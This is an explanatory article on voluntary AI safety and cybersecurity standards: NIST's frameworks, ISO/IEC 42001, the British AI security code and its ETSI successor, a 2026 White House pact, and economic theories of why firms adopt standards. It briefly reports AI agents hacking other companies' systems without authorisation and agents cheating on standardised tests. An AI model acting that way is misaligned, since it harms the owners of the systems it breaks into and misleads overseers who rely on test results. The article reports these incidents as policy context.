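# Voluntary AI Safety and Cybersecurity Standards: How They Are Written, Adopted and Enforced Without Legal Compulsion

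## What voluntary AI standards are and where they came from

Voluntary AI standards are published requirements or recommended practices for building, testing, securing and running AI systems. No law obliges organisations to follow them. Related instruments are also voluntary, including promises that companies make to governments, policies that companies write for themselves and certificates that outside bodies issue. Most of the texts specific to AI date from 2023 or later. In the United States, where Congress has passed no law on the safety of the most capable models, voluntary measures are the main federal means of governing those models.

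People use the word "standard" loosely. After President Trump met technology executives on 29 September 2026, The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish voluntary standards for AI. But the executives had signed a short list of promises, which differ from standards in who writes them and how outsiders check them.

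### Five kinds of instrument

A technical standard is a set of requirements written by a committee of experts under the rules of a standards body, in terms precise enough for an outsider to check. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies based in Geneva. To meet it, a company must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge, according to Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Because these requirements concern the organisation, ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, and it sets no limit on how often a chatbot may give dangerous advice.

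A risk framework is looser. It offers guidance on finding and handling risks, and users take what suits them. The main American one is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. CEPA points out that the AI RMF has no official certificate comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001. No official certifier therefore backs a company's claim to follow it.

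A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to act in a stated way, and governments often broker such promises. The current American example is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump signed in September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a comment for the Cato Institute, calls the commitment a path "toward a self-regulation standard". That is a fair description, because the companies promised to have controls but left most of the content for later. In December they agreed to have "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's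 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A company safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It has little in common with NIST's framework besides the name. An early example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which Anthropic writes, applies and can rewrite itself.

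A certificate is a written statement by an independent body that an organisation, process or product meets a standard. Amazon's cloud division AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001. Private certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits and issue the certificates, and in some countries an accreditation body vouches for the certifiers. According to CEPA, the certificate is evidence that an auditor has examined how a company manages AI, but it does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

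| Instrument | AI example | Who writes it | Who can adopt it | What happens if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | Expert committees of a standards body | Any organisation | No penalty, but no certificate either |
| Risk framework | NIST AI RMF | A government agency, after public comment | Any organisation, in whole or in part | Nothing formal |
| Government-brokered commitment | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | A government and companies together | The companies that sign | Criticism and political pressure, no fine |
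| Company safety framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | That company, though others can copy it | Criticism; the company can also change the text |
| Certificate | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | Any organisation that passes the audit | The certifier can withdraw it |

Some instruments fit none of these rows well. In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). The order behind it asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September the White House had still not published the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, companies outside the arrangement cannot adopt the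 framework and the public cannot tell who is following it.

### What "non-binding" means

A text is non-binding when no statute requires anyone to follow it or penalizes departing from it. The AI RMF is non-binding in this sense, and OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of national AI policies, uses that label. The Joint Commitment is also non-binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it.

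A standard is voluntary if no statute requires compliance and the text itself carries no penalties. A customer can still write the standard into a purchase contract, which puts a supplier that falls short of it in breach, or buy from a competitor that holds the certificate. In a negligence lawsuit, a plaintiff can cite a published standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Crowell's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says a draft NIST guide on AI and cybersecurity could become "a de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. This is a law firm's forecast about a draft, and a court might disagree.

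Ordinary law also applies to companies whether or not they have signed a voluntary standard, so a company can follow one and still be liable. OpenAI faces a class action over the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely on a Californian statute against computer intrusion and argue that the autonomous nature of the incident is no defence. Their claim does not depend on a broken pledge. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that voluntary promises are no substitute for legal exposure, and that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers will reduce the harm.

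European law gives some voluntary standards a legal effect. In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first European standard meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document quality control. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the law, according to CEPA. The standard will still be voluntary, since the Act requires providers to comply with the law but lets them prove it in another way.

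### Safety and cybersecurity

AI safety concerns the harm that a model may cause, whether because someone misuses it or because it acts in ways nobody intended. AI cybersecurity concerns protecting models and the systems around them from attackers. This includes protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

The AI RMF has separate checks for safety and security. For safety, an organisation should show that the remaining risk is tolerable and that the system "can fail safely", especially when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. For security, the organisation evaluates and documents how well the system resists attack and recovers from it. NIST has also been producing guidance on security alone. Its draft Cyber AI Profile, the subject of the Crowell note, adds AI-specific priorities to the agency's general Cybersecurity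 Framework. Public consultation on the draft ran from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity framework profile for Artificial Intelligence*. In November 2026 the agency released a draft catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, which sorts them by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities (NIST, 2026).

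Safety and security overlap in at least two areas, the theft of model weights and the use of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. A thief who runs a stolen model is free of the developer's monitoring and can try to remove its safeguards, so a security failure becomes a safety problem. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems. These were safety failures for the developers, because nobody wanted the agents to do this, and security breaches for the companies that were hacked. The September signatories responded with a promise that covers both safety and security, to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted by The Straits Times.

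Formal standards have been slower to cover AI agents. In a keynote for an American National Standards Institute summit, Schlenoff listed an AI Agent Standards Initiative that began in February 2026 and said no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The AI RMF is open to organisations of any size in any sector. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and divides risk management into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which contain 19 categories and 72 more specific outcomes. Govern covers the organisation's written policies, clear roles, executives who take responsibility for decisions about risk, an inventory of AI systems and a procedure for retiring them. Under Map, the organisation documents the context of a particular system, including its purpose, its users, the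 limits of its knowledge, which components come from suppliers and whom it could harm, and then makes a first decision on whether to go ahead. Measure means testing the system before deployment and regularly afterwards for reliability, safety, security, privacy, bias and other properties, with help from independent assessors or from internal experts who were not its front-line developers. Under Manage, the organisation ranks the risks it has found and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also keeps the means to switch off a system that does not perform as intended, and it reports incidents to the people affected. Govern applies throughout the other three functions, and NIST expects most users to begin with it and then move on to Map.

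NIST stresses that the actions are not a checklist, and a small organisation may use only some of them. The framework contains no threshold for acceptable risk, so each organisation sets its own tolerance, subject to any applicable law or sector rules. The safety check then compares the remaining risk with that tolerance. Two developers could therefore apply the whole framework to the same model and reach opposite decisions about releasing it. In 2023 NIST had no evidence that the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy, and it left that evaluation to future work.

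Supplements have followed, including a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure in April 2026. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page notes that Version 1.0 is under revision. According to NIST, the White House ordered changes in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, including removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. One of the six Govern categories covers workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, so the revision will alter the core of the document as well as its introduction.

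### Origins and timeline

Much of this material comes from fields older than modern AI. NIST adapted its definition of risk from ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, and the Cyber AI Profile extends a cybersecurity guide that was not written for AI. NIST argued that AI needed a separate framework because AI systems differ from ordinary software: the data behind them can change over time in ways that alter their behaviour, and their complexity makes failures hard to detect. Congress had already directed NIST to write such a framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, but did not require companies to use it.

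The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that tests advanced models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* page. On the day of the September 2026 accord, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By November, CAISI appeared in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

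| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January 2023 | NIST releases the AI RMF 1.0. |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy. |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI. |
| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001. |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. |
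| 26 July 2024 | NIST releases its generative AI profile. |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 executive order. |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI. |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House orders a revision of the AI RMF. |
| 16 December 2025 | NIST opens its consultation on the Cyber AI Profile. |
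| January 2026 | Britain's accreditation service approves its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first European standard in support of the AI Act. |
| August 2026 | The White House finalises a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. |
| 3 December 2026 | The six companies agree to hire external auditors by 31 December, The Jerusalem Post reports. |

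## How AI safety and security standards are written

Government agencies, formal standards organisations and industry groups write AI standards under different rules about who may draft, comment and vote. An agency such as NIST publishes drafts, takes comments and decides the final text itself. At a formal standards organisation, expert committees write the text and member bodies vote on it. Industry groups set their own procedures. A document can pass from one kind of body to another, as a British code on AI security did in 2025.

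### NIST: public drafts and comments

NIST often begins with a concept note or outline that describes the planned document. Staff then use workshops and written comments to write a full draft, publish it for more comments and revise it. Anyone may comment, but nobody outside the agency votes, and NIST decides which suggestions to accept.

NIST began this process for its work on AI in critical infrastructure with the concept note of April 2026. The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) had reached a full draft four months earlier. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) divided the profile's subject into three tasks called Secure, Thwart and Defend. Secure means securing an organisation's own AI systems, Thwart means protecting it against attackers who use AI, for instance to write targeted phishing messages, and Defend means using AI in its own defence.

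The profile sets priorities, and NIST is preparing "control overlays" for particular safeguards. An overlay adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, to one kind of use. NIST published a draft outline of overlays for AI in January 2026. It also plans a standard for high-security AI data centres, which the White House requested. It will hold a workshop with industry, look for gaps in existing data-centre standards, write a baseline standard with stricter add-ons, and produce an overlay. NIST intends to weigh security against construction delays and operational friction, so the strictness of the baseline will depend partly on what builders say they can tolerate.

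Work on standards for AI agents is at an earlier stage. Around the time the AI Agent Standards Initiative began in February 2026, CAISI, NIST's centre for testing advanced models, asked the public how to measure agents' security and how to limit and monitor their access to other systems. It received about 400 submissions and held a workshop to classify the tools that agents use. In March it listed guidelines on agent security as still to come. CAISI's research has found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt their methods, and that agents try to cheat on standardised tests. This suggests one reason the guidelines are hard to write, since an unsafe agent could pass a standard that relied on a fixed test.

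NIST also writes proposals for other bodies to finish. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project for "zero drafts", which are preliminary standards that it will submit to private standards organisations. People interested in AI standards had told NIST that the standards were needed quickly and that the committees lacked many kinds of expertise. Solving both problems is difficult because wider participation usually takes longer. NIST therefore gathers views before the formal process starts. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists four channels for this: email, listening sessions arranged by outside organisations, a working group on standards coordination, and the NIST AI consortium, which has more than 290 member organisations.

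NIST proposed four topics and chose two, the documentation of models and datasets and the testing of AI systems. The other two were technical measures against synthetic content, such as watermarks, and a common vocabulary for the parts of an AI system. NIST published an outline for the documentation topic, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), in September 2025 and the full draft in July 2026. The scope changed from transparency between "AI stakeholders" in the outline to documentation for the public in the full draft, which gives guidance and lists fields that developers should or could fill in.

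Comments on the draft closed on 16 September 2026, about 18 months after the project began. The draft must be revised before it goes to any standards organisation, which can then change it and will hold its own votes. The pilot may shorten the later stages, but there is no evidence so far that it shortens the whole process.

### ISO and IEC: votes by national bodies

ISO and IEC write AI standards in subcommittee SC 42 of JTC 1, their joint technical committee on information technology. The voting members are national standards bodies, one per country. These bodies nominate experts from companies, universities and governments, who draft the standards in working groups.

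ISO and IEC write standards under a shared rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives. A project starts when a committee's participating members approve a proposal and enough of them promise to supply experts. A working group writes a draft, and national bodies comment on it. At the enquiry stage, all national members normally have 12 weeks to vote on a Draft International Standard. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text then needs technical changes, the members vote again on a final draft. The target for completing a project is usually 18 to 36 months.

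The drafters aim for consensus before each vote. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, so it does not require unanimity. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of a standards body in which civil-society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them object to a decision. The other participants can still declare consensus if virtually all of them agree and they have made a genuine effort to resolve the objections.

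Mueller and Yoo, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, favour private standards but criticise ISO and IEC for limiting access. Independent experts and campaign groups have to go through national bodies, which each set their own rules on membership and decisions. Consumer and civil-society groups can apply for "liaison" status in a technical committee, but their voting rights are limited and they have to lobby others to influence the result. Readers also have to buy the standards. A small charity that wants to know what a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has promised must pay 199 Swiss francs (about $250) for the document.

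### From a British code to a European standard

The British code went from a government proposal to a formal standard. It started from guidelines on secure AI development that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023, with the endorsement of 19 international partners. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then drafted a voluntary code with 12 principles and consulted on it from 15 May to 9 August 2024. From the start, DSIT planned to take the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of the three standards bodies that the EU officially recognises.

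DSIT received 123 responses to its call for views, 68% of them from organisations, many of which were trade or membership bodies, according to the UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security* (2025). Of the individuals, 44% were cybersecurity or IT professionals and 20% were academics. Among the 116 who answered the main question, 80% supported the plan for a code followed by a global standard, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, and others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory at once.

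Respondents were less satisfied with the level of detail. Only 45% thought the draft was detailed enough to improve security, 32% did not, and 23% did not know. The government nevertheless described the 45% as a majority. It kept the code short because it did not want to be prescriptive, and put the detail into a separate guide, which it commissioned from the technology company Kainos. According to NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the guide's lead author was John Sotiropoulos, a co-chair at the software security group OWASP.

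The UK government published the final version of its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code has 13 principles, grouped into five phases.

| Phase | Principles | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Threat and risk management; 4. Human responsibility | Train staff in AI security; give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs |
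| Secure development | 5. Protection of assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing | Keep an inventory of assets; publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities; record where public training data came from; test models for security before release |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with users | Tell users how the system will use and store their data, and how it may fail |
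| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates; 12. Monitoring | Provide security updates where possible; log what the system and its users do |
| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal | Delete data and configuration details securely when retiring a system |

The principles apply to different groups. "Developers" create or adapt a model or system, "system operators" deploy it, and "data custodians" control the data it uses. One company may belong to all three groups. In the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so an organisation that wants to follow the code has to meet at least the requirements.

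After the consultation, DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on disposal, and a category for people and technologies that an AI system affects indirectly. It replaced the term "data controller" with "data custodian" because "data controller" has another meaning in data protection law. It also removed fixed time limits from the rules on staff training and made the ability to restore a system to a known good state a recommendation instead of a requirement. The government reported that it had made continuous monitoring of infrastructure a requirement, but the published code still uses "should" in that provision, which makes it a recommendation.

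Another addition requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where model weights or training data could be confidential. The code sets no minimum level of protection and does not specify which attackers a developer should be able to keep out. It recommends but does not require independent security testers.

The government chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI's committee on securing AI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, by April 2025, less than three months after the code's publication. The committee then proposed it as a European Standard, which requires the approval of national standards bodies. The September 2025 draft went to a combined public enquiry and vote, in which ETSI consulted the national bodies of more than 30 European countries, according to ETSI's *A world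 first* (2026). Slovenia's catalogue of standards lists 30 November as the end of the enquiry. ETSI adopted the standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025 and announced it in January 2026. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it.

The standard was adopted almost 19 months after the British consultation opened. All 13 principles remained, with small changes to their titles, but the references changed more. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the specification, has 21 "normative" references, meaning documents that a user needs to apply the text. They include material from Google, Amazon, Cisco and Nvidia, and a test version of OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), the European standard, lists all 21 as background reading.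 The change matters because a standard that depends on a company's own policy gives that company some control over what everyone else must do.

The European standard also refers to a separate document, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a system conforms. That document was still in development when techUK, a British trade association, published *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. According to the article, the UK government will update its own code to match ETSI's text.

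ETSI's list of the main participants includes its committee members, British government departments, foreign governments, industry, academia and other standards bodies, but no consumer or civil-society organisation. Some of these organisations may still have commented, but the evidence for broad participation is stronger for countries and companies than for the people who will use the systems.

### Delays in Europe and drafting by industry groups

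The other two recognised European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards that support the EU's AI Act in their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). The European Commission asked for these standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The first one, on quality management, came out in July 2026, more than a year late.

The delay was partly because JTC 21 began work before the law was finished. Legislators had designed the Act around single-purpose AI systems and had to overhaul the draft after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They adopted the final text only in June 2024. The committee also had a harder task than ETSI, which started from a complete government code and wrote baseline requirements. JTC 21 has to turn broad legal duties into instructions companies can use to show compliance, and experts from many countries have to agree on each text.

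In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure by allowing JTC 21 to publish a standard after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual final vote. They also assigned a small group of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. Mueller and Yoo warn about such shortcuts in general, because short comment periods can shut out groups without the staff to respond in time and quick votes can leave a minority feeling ignored.

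Industry groups avoid most of these steps. The Frontier Model Forum, a small alliance of leading developers founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, identifies best practices for building advanced models safely and securely. Its members know these models first-hand and can publish advice without the votes of national bodies. But the companies that would bear the cost of a strict practice also decide whether to recommend it.

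Other groups have a wider membership. The Partnership on AI brings technology companies and civil-society organisations together to write guidance on ethical AI development. MLCommons, a consortium with a mixed membership, produces benchmarks, which are standard tests of a system's performance, quality or safety. The industry-led Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity writes technical standards for certifying where an image or video came from. A text from any of these groups can become a standard in practice if enough companies use it.

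### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo argue that private, voluntary standards are the best available way to govern AI. They compare standards with government regulation as it works in practice, and argue that because both have faults, standards shouldn't be rejected for falling short of an ideal.

Mueller and Yoo base part of their case on speed, because legislatures and agencies learn about new technology late and then have to follow long procedures. Their examples include the AI Act's overhaul after ChatGPT and the use of computing power to decide which models a law covers. The AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in training, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have used 10<sup>26</sup>. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with far less computing.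 Mueller and Yoo think a standards body could revise such a threshold sooner, because its members build the technology and the body needs no new legal authority.

They also expect competition to improve the rules. Companies can ignore a poor private standard, but everyone has to follow a regulator's poor technical choice. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and other web developers grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force and founded the World Wide Web Consortium, which went on to standardise the web. Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth for connecting devices to home networks because it was faster and had a longer range.

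These examples are weaker evidence for safety standards, because a buyer soon notices a slow wireless connection but may never notice that a developer has protected its model weights badly. Mueller and Yoo concede that some AI standards impose costs and bring the company no immediate benefit, and that companies may prefer the standards body with the most lenient rules. But they argue that public criticism, lawsuits and the threat of regulation would push companies towards stricter standards. Their case for private standards therefore depends partly on a government being willing to regulate.

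Private standards also work better across borders. A company can apply one standard everywhere instead of building a different system for each country, whereas a national law usually applies only within the country that passed it. However, governments compete for influence over these standards. Mueller and Yoo cite a Wall Street Journal report about a leadership election at 3GPP, the body that develops mobile phone standards. The Chinese company Huawei had a candidate, and representatives of other Chinese companies were expected to prove they had voted for that candidate.

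### Capture, participation and speed

Critics of private standards worry that large companies will control them. These companies can pay specialists to follow every proposal and submit many of their own. They also understand the technology better than most other participants, and can favour designs that raise smaller rivals' costs or protect the large companies' interests at the public's expense. Mueller and Yoo cite a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that civil-society groups lack the time for standards work, struggle with its complicated procedures and sometimes cannot meet the eligibility rules.

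Mueller and Yoo reply that regulation has the same weakness. They cite a study that found industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups had. They add that AI companies, such as chip makers, cloud providers and model developers, have competing interests. This makes it harder for one company to dominate a committee, but it protects the public less when the companies agree, as they may about the cost of outside testing.

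Their proposed remedies are more convincing. A standards body could require consensus within each group of participants, so that companies could not outvote civil society, and governments could pay for poorer groups to take part. But they acknowledge that several of the bodies now writing AI standards, especially ISO and IEC, have serious shortcomings. The argument is strongest for standards bodies that have not yet adopted these reforms.

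The record on speed is also mixed. ETSI took about ten months to turn the British code into a European standard, while JTC 21's first publication came more than three years after the Commission's request. Private standard-setting can be fast when a finished text already exists and the requirements are general.

Writing standards faster can also produce bad ones. In the 1980s ISO planned a set of network standards, called Open Systems Interconnection, before engineers had tested much of it in practice. Many governments backed it, but it proved too complex and lost to the internet protocols, whose designers tested working versions first. In its 2024 plan for AI standards, NIST similarly warned that a standard written before the science supports it may be unhelpful or even technically incoherent. Deciding when to write a standard is harder for AI safety than it was for networks, because people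 may be harmed while experts wait for better evidence.

### Process rules and measurable safety

ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF do not set a level of safety that a product must reach, and other AI standards share this limit. Most of the AI standards from ISO and IEC so far concern management, governance and terminology. The British code is more technical, but it lets a system operator choose controls based partly on their cost and its own "corporate risk tolerance". NIST's planned standard on testing will offer a general framework for organisations to define their own requirements, rather than focus on particular test methods.

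Mueller and Yoo want standards to turn broad principles into concrete measures that an outsider can verify, but they oppose regulation based on measured results because they think AI's risks are too varied and complex for simple performance targets. A private committee writing standards faces the same difficulty. Industry experts may find better tests than a regulator would, and process rules have some value in the meantime, since an incident plan or a log of an agent's actions is useful even if nobody can measure the remaining risk. But CAISI's finding that benchmarks overstate security suggests that the problem is partly the science of measurement, which a change in drafting procedure cannot fix.

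## Why companies adopt standards they are free to ignore

A company considering a voluntary standard weighs its cost against the possible benefits of more sales, cheaper insurance, less exposure to lawsuits and a lower chance of stricter laws. Economists and political scientists developed the main theories of this choice long before AI standards existed, by studying job applicants and polluting factories. There is less evidence about AI companies, and much of it comes from firms that sell audits or advice.

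### A simple decision rule

In its simplest form, a company adopts a standard when

c < m + i + l + p × d

Adopting a standard costs the company c. The benefits include m, the value of extra sales; i, the saving on insurance or finance; and l, the fall in expected legal liability, which depends on how courts and legislatures treat companies that followed a standard. The company's adoption also lowers the chance of binding rules by p, and those rules would cost the company d.

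The cost goes well beyond the certifier's fee. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) discusses ISO 14001, a 1996 management-system standard that is an environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. It cites an estimate of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site to set up the required system and pay for the first outside audit. Companies must also keep paying for paperwork, staff time and annual audits. An audit can also uncover breaches of the law, which a regulator may punish. For an AI developer, the cost includes any delay to a product while staff run tests or write documents.

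The figures below are invented, and could stand for millions of dollars.

| Situation | m | i | l | p × d | Total benefit | Decision when c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation is a serious threat | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 × 30 = 3 | 6.5 | Adopt |
| The threat fades | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 | 4.1 | Do not adopt |
| The threat stays low, but a large customer demands the certificate | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 | 5.1 | Adopt |

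In the first two rows, sales, insurance and liability together are worth 3.5, so the company adopts only if p × d adds more than 1.5. With d at 30, p must be above 0.05. In the third row, the large customer barely makes up for the lost threat, and a slightly more expensive audit would reverse the decision.

Managers have to guess most of these numbers, and some adopt a standard because they or their staff think it is right. Managers can also pass up profitable measures. Thomas Lyon, an economist, gives an example in the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003). An environmental group helped Dow Chemical find changes at one plant that cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to run similar projects, and none accepted. The rule is therefore more useful for judging which way a change in incentives pushes companies than for predicting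 what a particular company will do.

### Standards as clubs

Potoski and Prakash treat a voluntary programme as a club. Its members share what economists call a "club good", a benefit that many members can use without depleting it and that the club can deny to non-members. Here the benefit is the programme's good name. A company could take the same measures by itself and keep any savings, but outsiders see little of what happens inside a company and might never give it credit. Membership gives them an easy way to tell the company apart from others. In the decision rule, the club mainly adds to m.

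People who can reward the company have to recognise the standard. Potoski and Prakash interviewed managers at three plants with ISO 14001 certificates, and only one thought the certificate was a signal to consumers. Another said it made suppliers and vendors aware of the plant's attention to the environment, but doubted that most consumers recognised it. Ford had begun requiring its suppliers to have certificates. All nine regulators the researchers contacted took the standard as a sign of some commitment, although one said very few regulators would give certified sites "an auto pass". ISO/IEC 42001 probably has a similar audience. Few chatbot users have heard of it, but a bank's purchasing department may ask for it.

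The law also influenced which sites joined. Of the 3,709 American industrial sites in the study, 151 had a certificate by December 2001. Sites were more likely to be certified if they had received more government inspections or were in states with stricter rules on hazardous air pollution. Other things being equal, the predicted chance of joining rose from 1.9% for a site with few inspections to 2.6% for one with many. Potoski and Prakash also found that certified sites spent less time in breach of air-pollution rules than they otherwise would have, but they do not claim that the standard would still work if the rules were weaker.

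Free-riding by members weakens a club. *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, by Prakash and Potoski, separates the decision to join from the later decision to follow the rules or shirk. A shirker benefits from the club's good name while other members pay to maintain it. If outsiders find out, the members who comply lose some of that benefit. Outside audits are the usual defence, and managers and regulators repeatedly told Prakash and Potoski that ISO 14001 audits helped prevent deliberate shirking.

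Competition can also weaken the club. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash describe a tension between attracting members and upholding standards. A demanding programme does more for its members' reputations than a lenient one, but it may attract fewer members. AI developers racing to release products have a reason to choose the lenient programme, or to join none if their customers care more about a model's abilities. Membership also stops distinguishing a company once all its competitors have joined.

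### Self-regulation to forestall law

The p × d term comes from a different line of research. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, working paper 1998, journal article 2000) examines when an industry can avoid regulation by restraining itself first. In its three-stage model, companies begin by choosing how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter law, and if they do, the companies lobby against them. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods under the resulting rules.

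To lobby, consumers have to inform themselves, find allies and put pressure on politicians. They will settle for a voluntary cut somewhat smaller than the one they could win through politics to avoid that effort and expense. The industry can exploit this by cutting just enough to keep them from lobbying.

How much the companies do voluntarily depends on how much it costs consumers to organise. If the cost is very high, consumers pose no threat and the companies do nothing. As the cost falls, the threat becomes real and the companies must offer more. If organising becomes very cheap, keeping consumers out of politics may cost so much that the companies prefer to stop volunteering and fight the law. The p in the decision rule must therefore be the change that adoption makes to the chance of regulation, which is close to zero when no law is coming or when a law is coming whatever the company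 does.

Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation leads companies to pollute less. They compared American states between 1987 and 1992, using releases of 17 toxic chemicals that no regulation then limited. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat, and found that states with more members per head had lower releases relative to industrial output. People who care about the environment may also move to cleaner states, so the researchers used a statistical method meant to allow for this. Their measure of the threat is still indirect, because no one recorded what the companies' managers feared.

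In the model, consumers are better off when voluntary action heads off a law than they would have been after a political fight. Consumers could still lobby, and because the voluntary cuts already count, lobbying would lead to more total abatement than if the companies had done nothing. If consumers choose not to lobby, they must prefer the voluntary cuts to a political fight. This reasoning assumes that companies cannot undo the voluntary measures, which fits AI badly. A factory that has installed cleaner machinery will probably keep it, but an AI developer can rewrite a safety policy once legislators have moved on. The public may then have given up a law in exchange for commitments that no longer hold.

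Free-riding is a serious problem because a lower chance of regulation benefits every company in the industry, including those that did not adopt the standard. Suppose that ten companies each have the figures in the first row of the table, and that each adoption lowers the chance of regulation by 0.01, for a total of 0.10 if all ten adopt. A company deciding alone counts a benefit of only 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 from the lower chance of regulation. This brings its total benefit to 3.8, which is less than the cost of 5, so it declines, and the other nine do the same. If all ten adopted, each would receive a benefit of 6.5, which is more than the cost.

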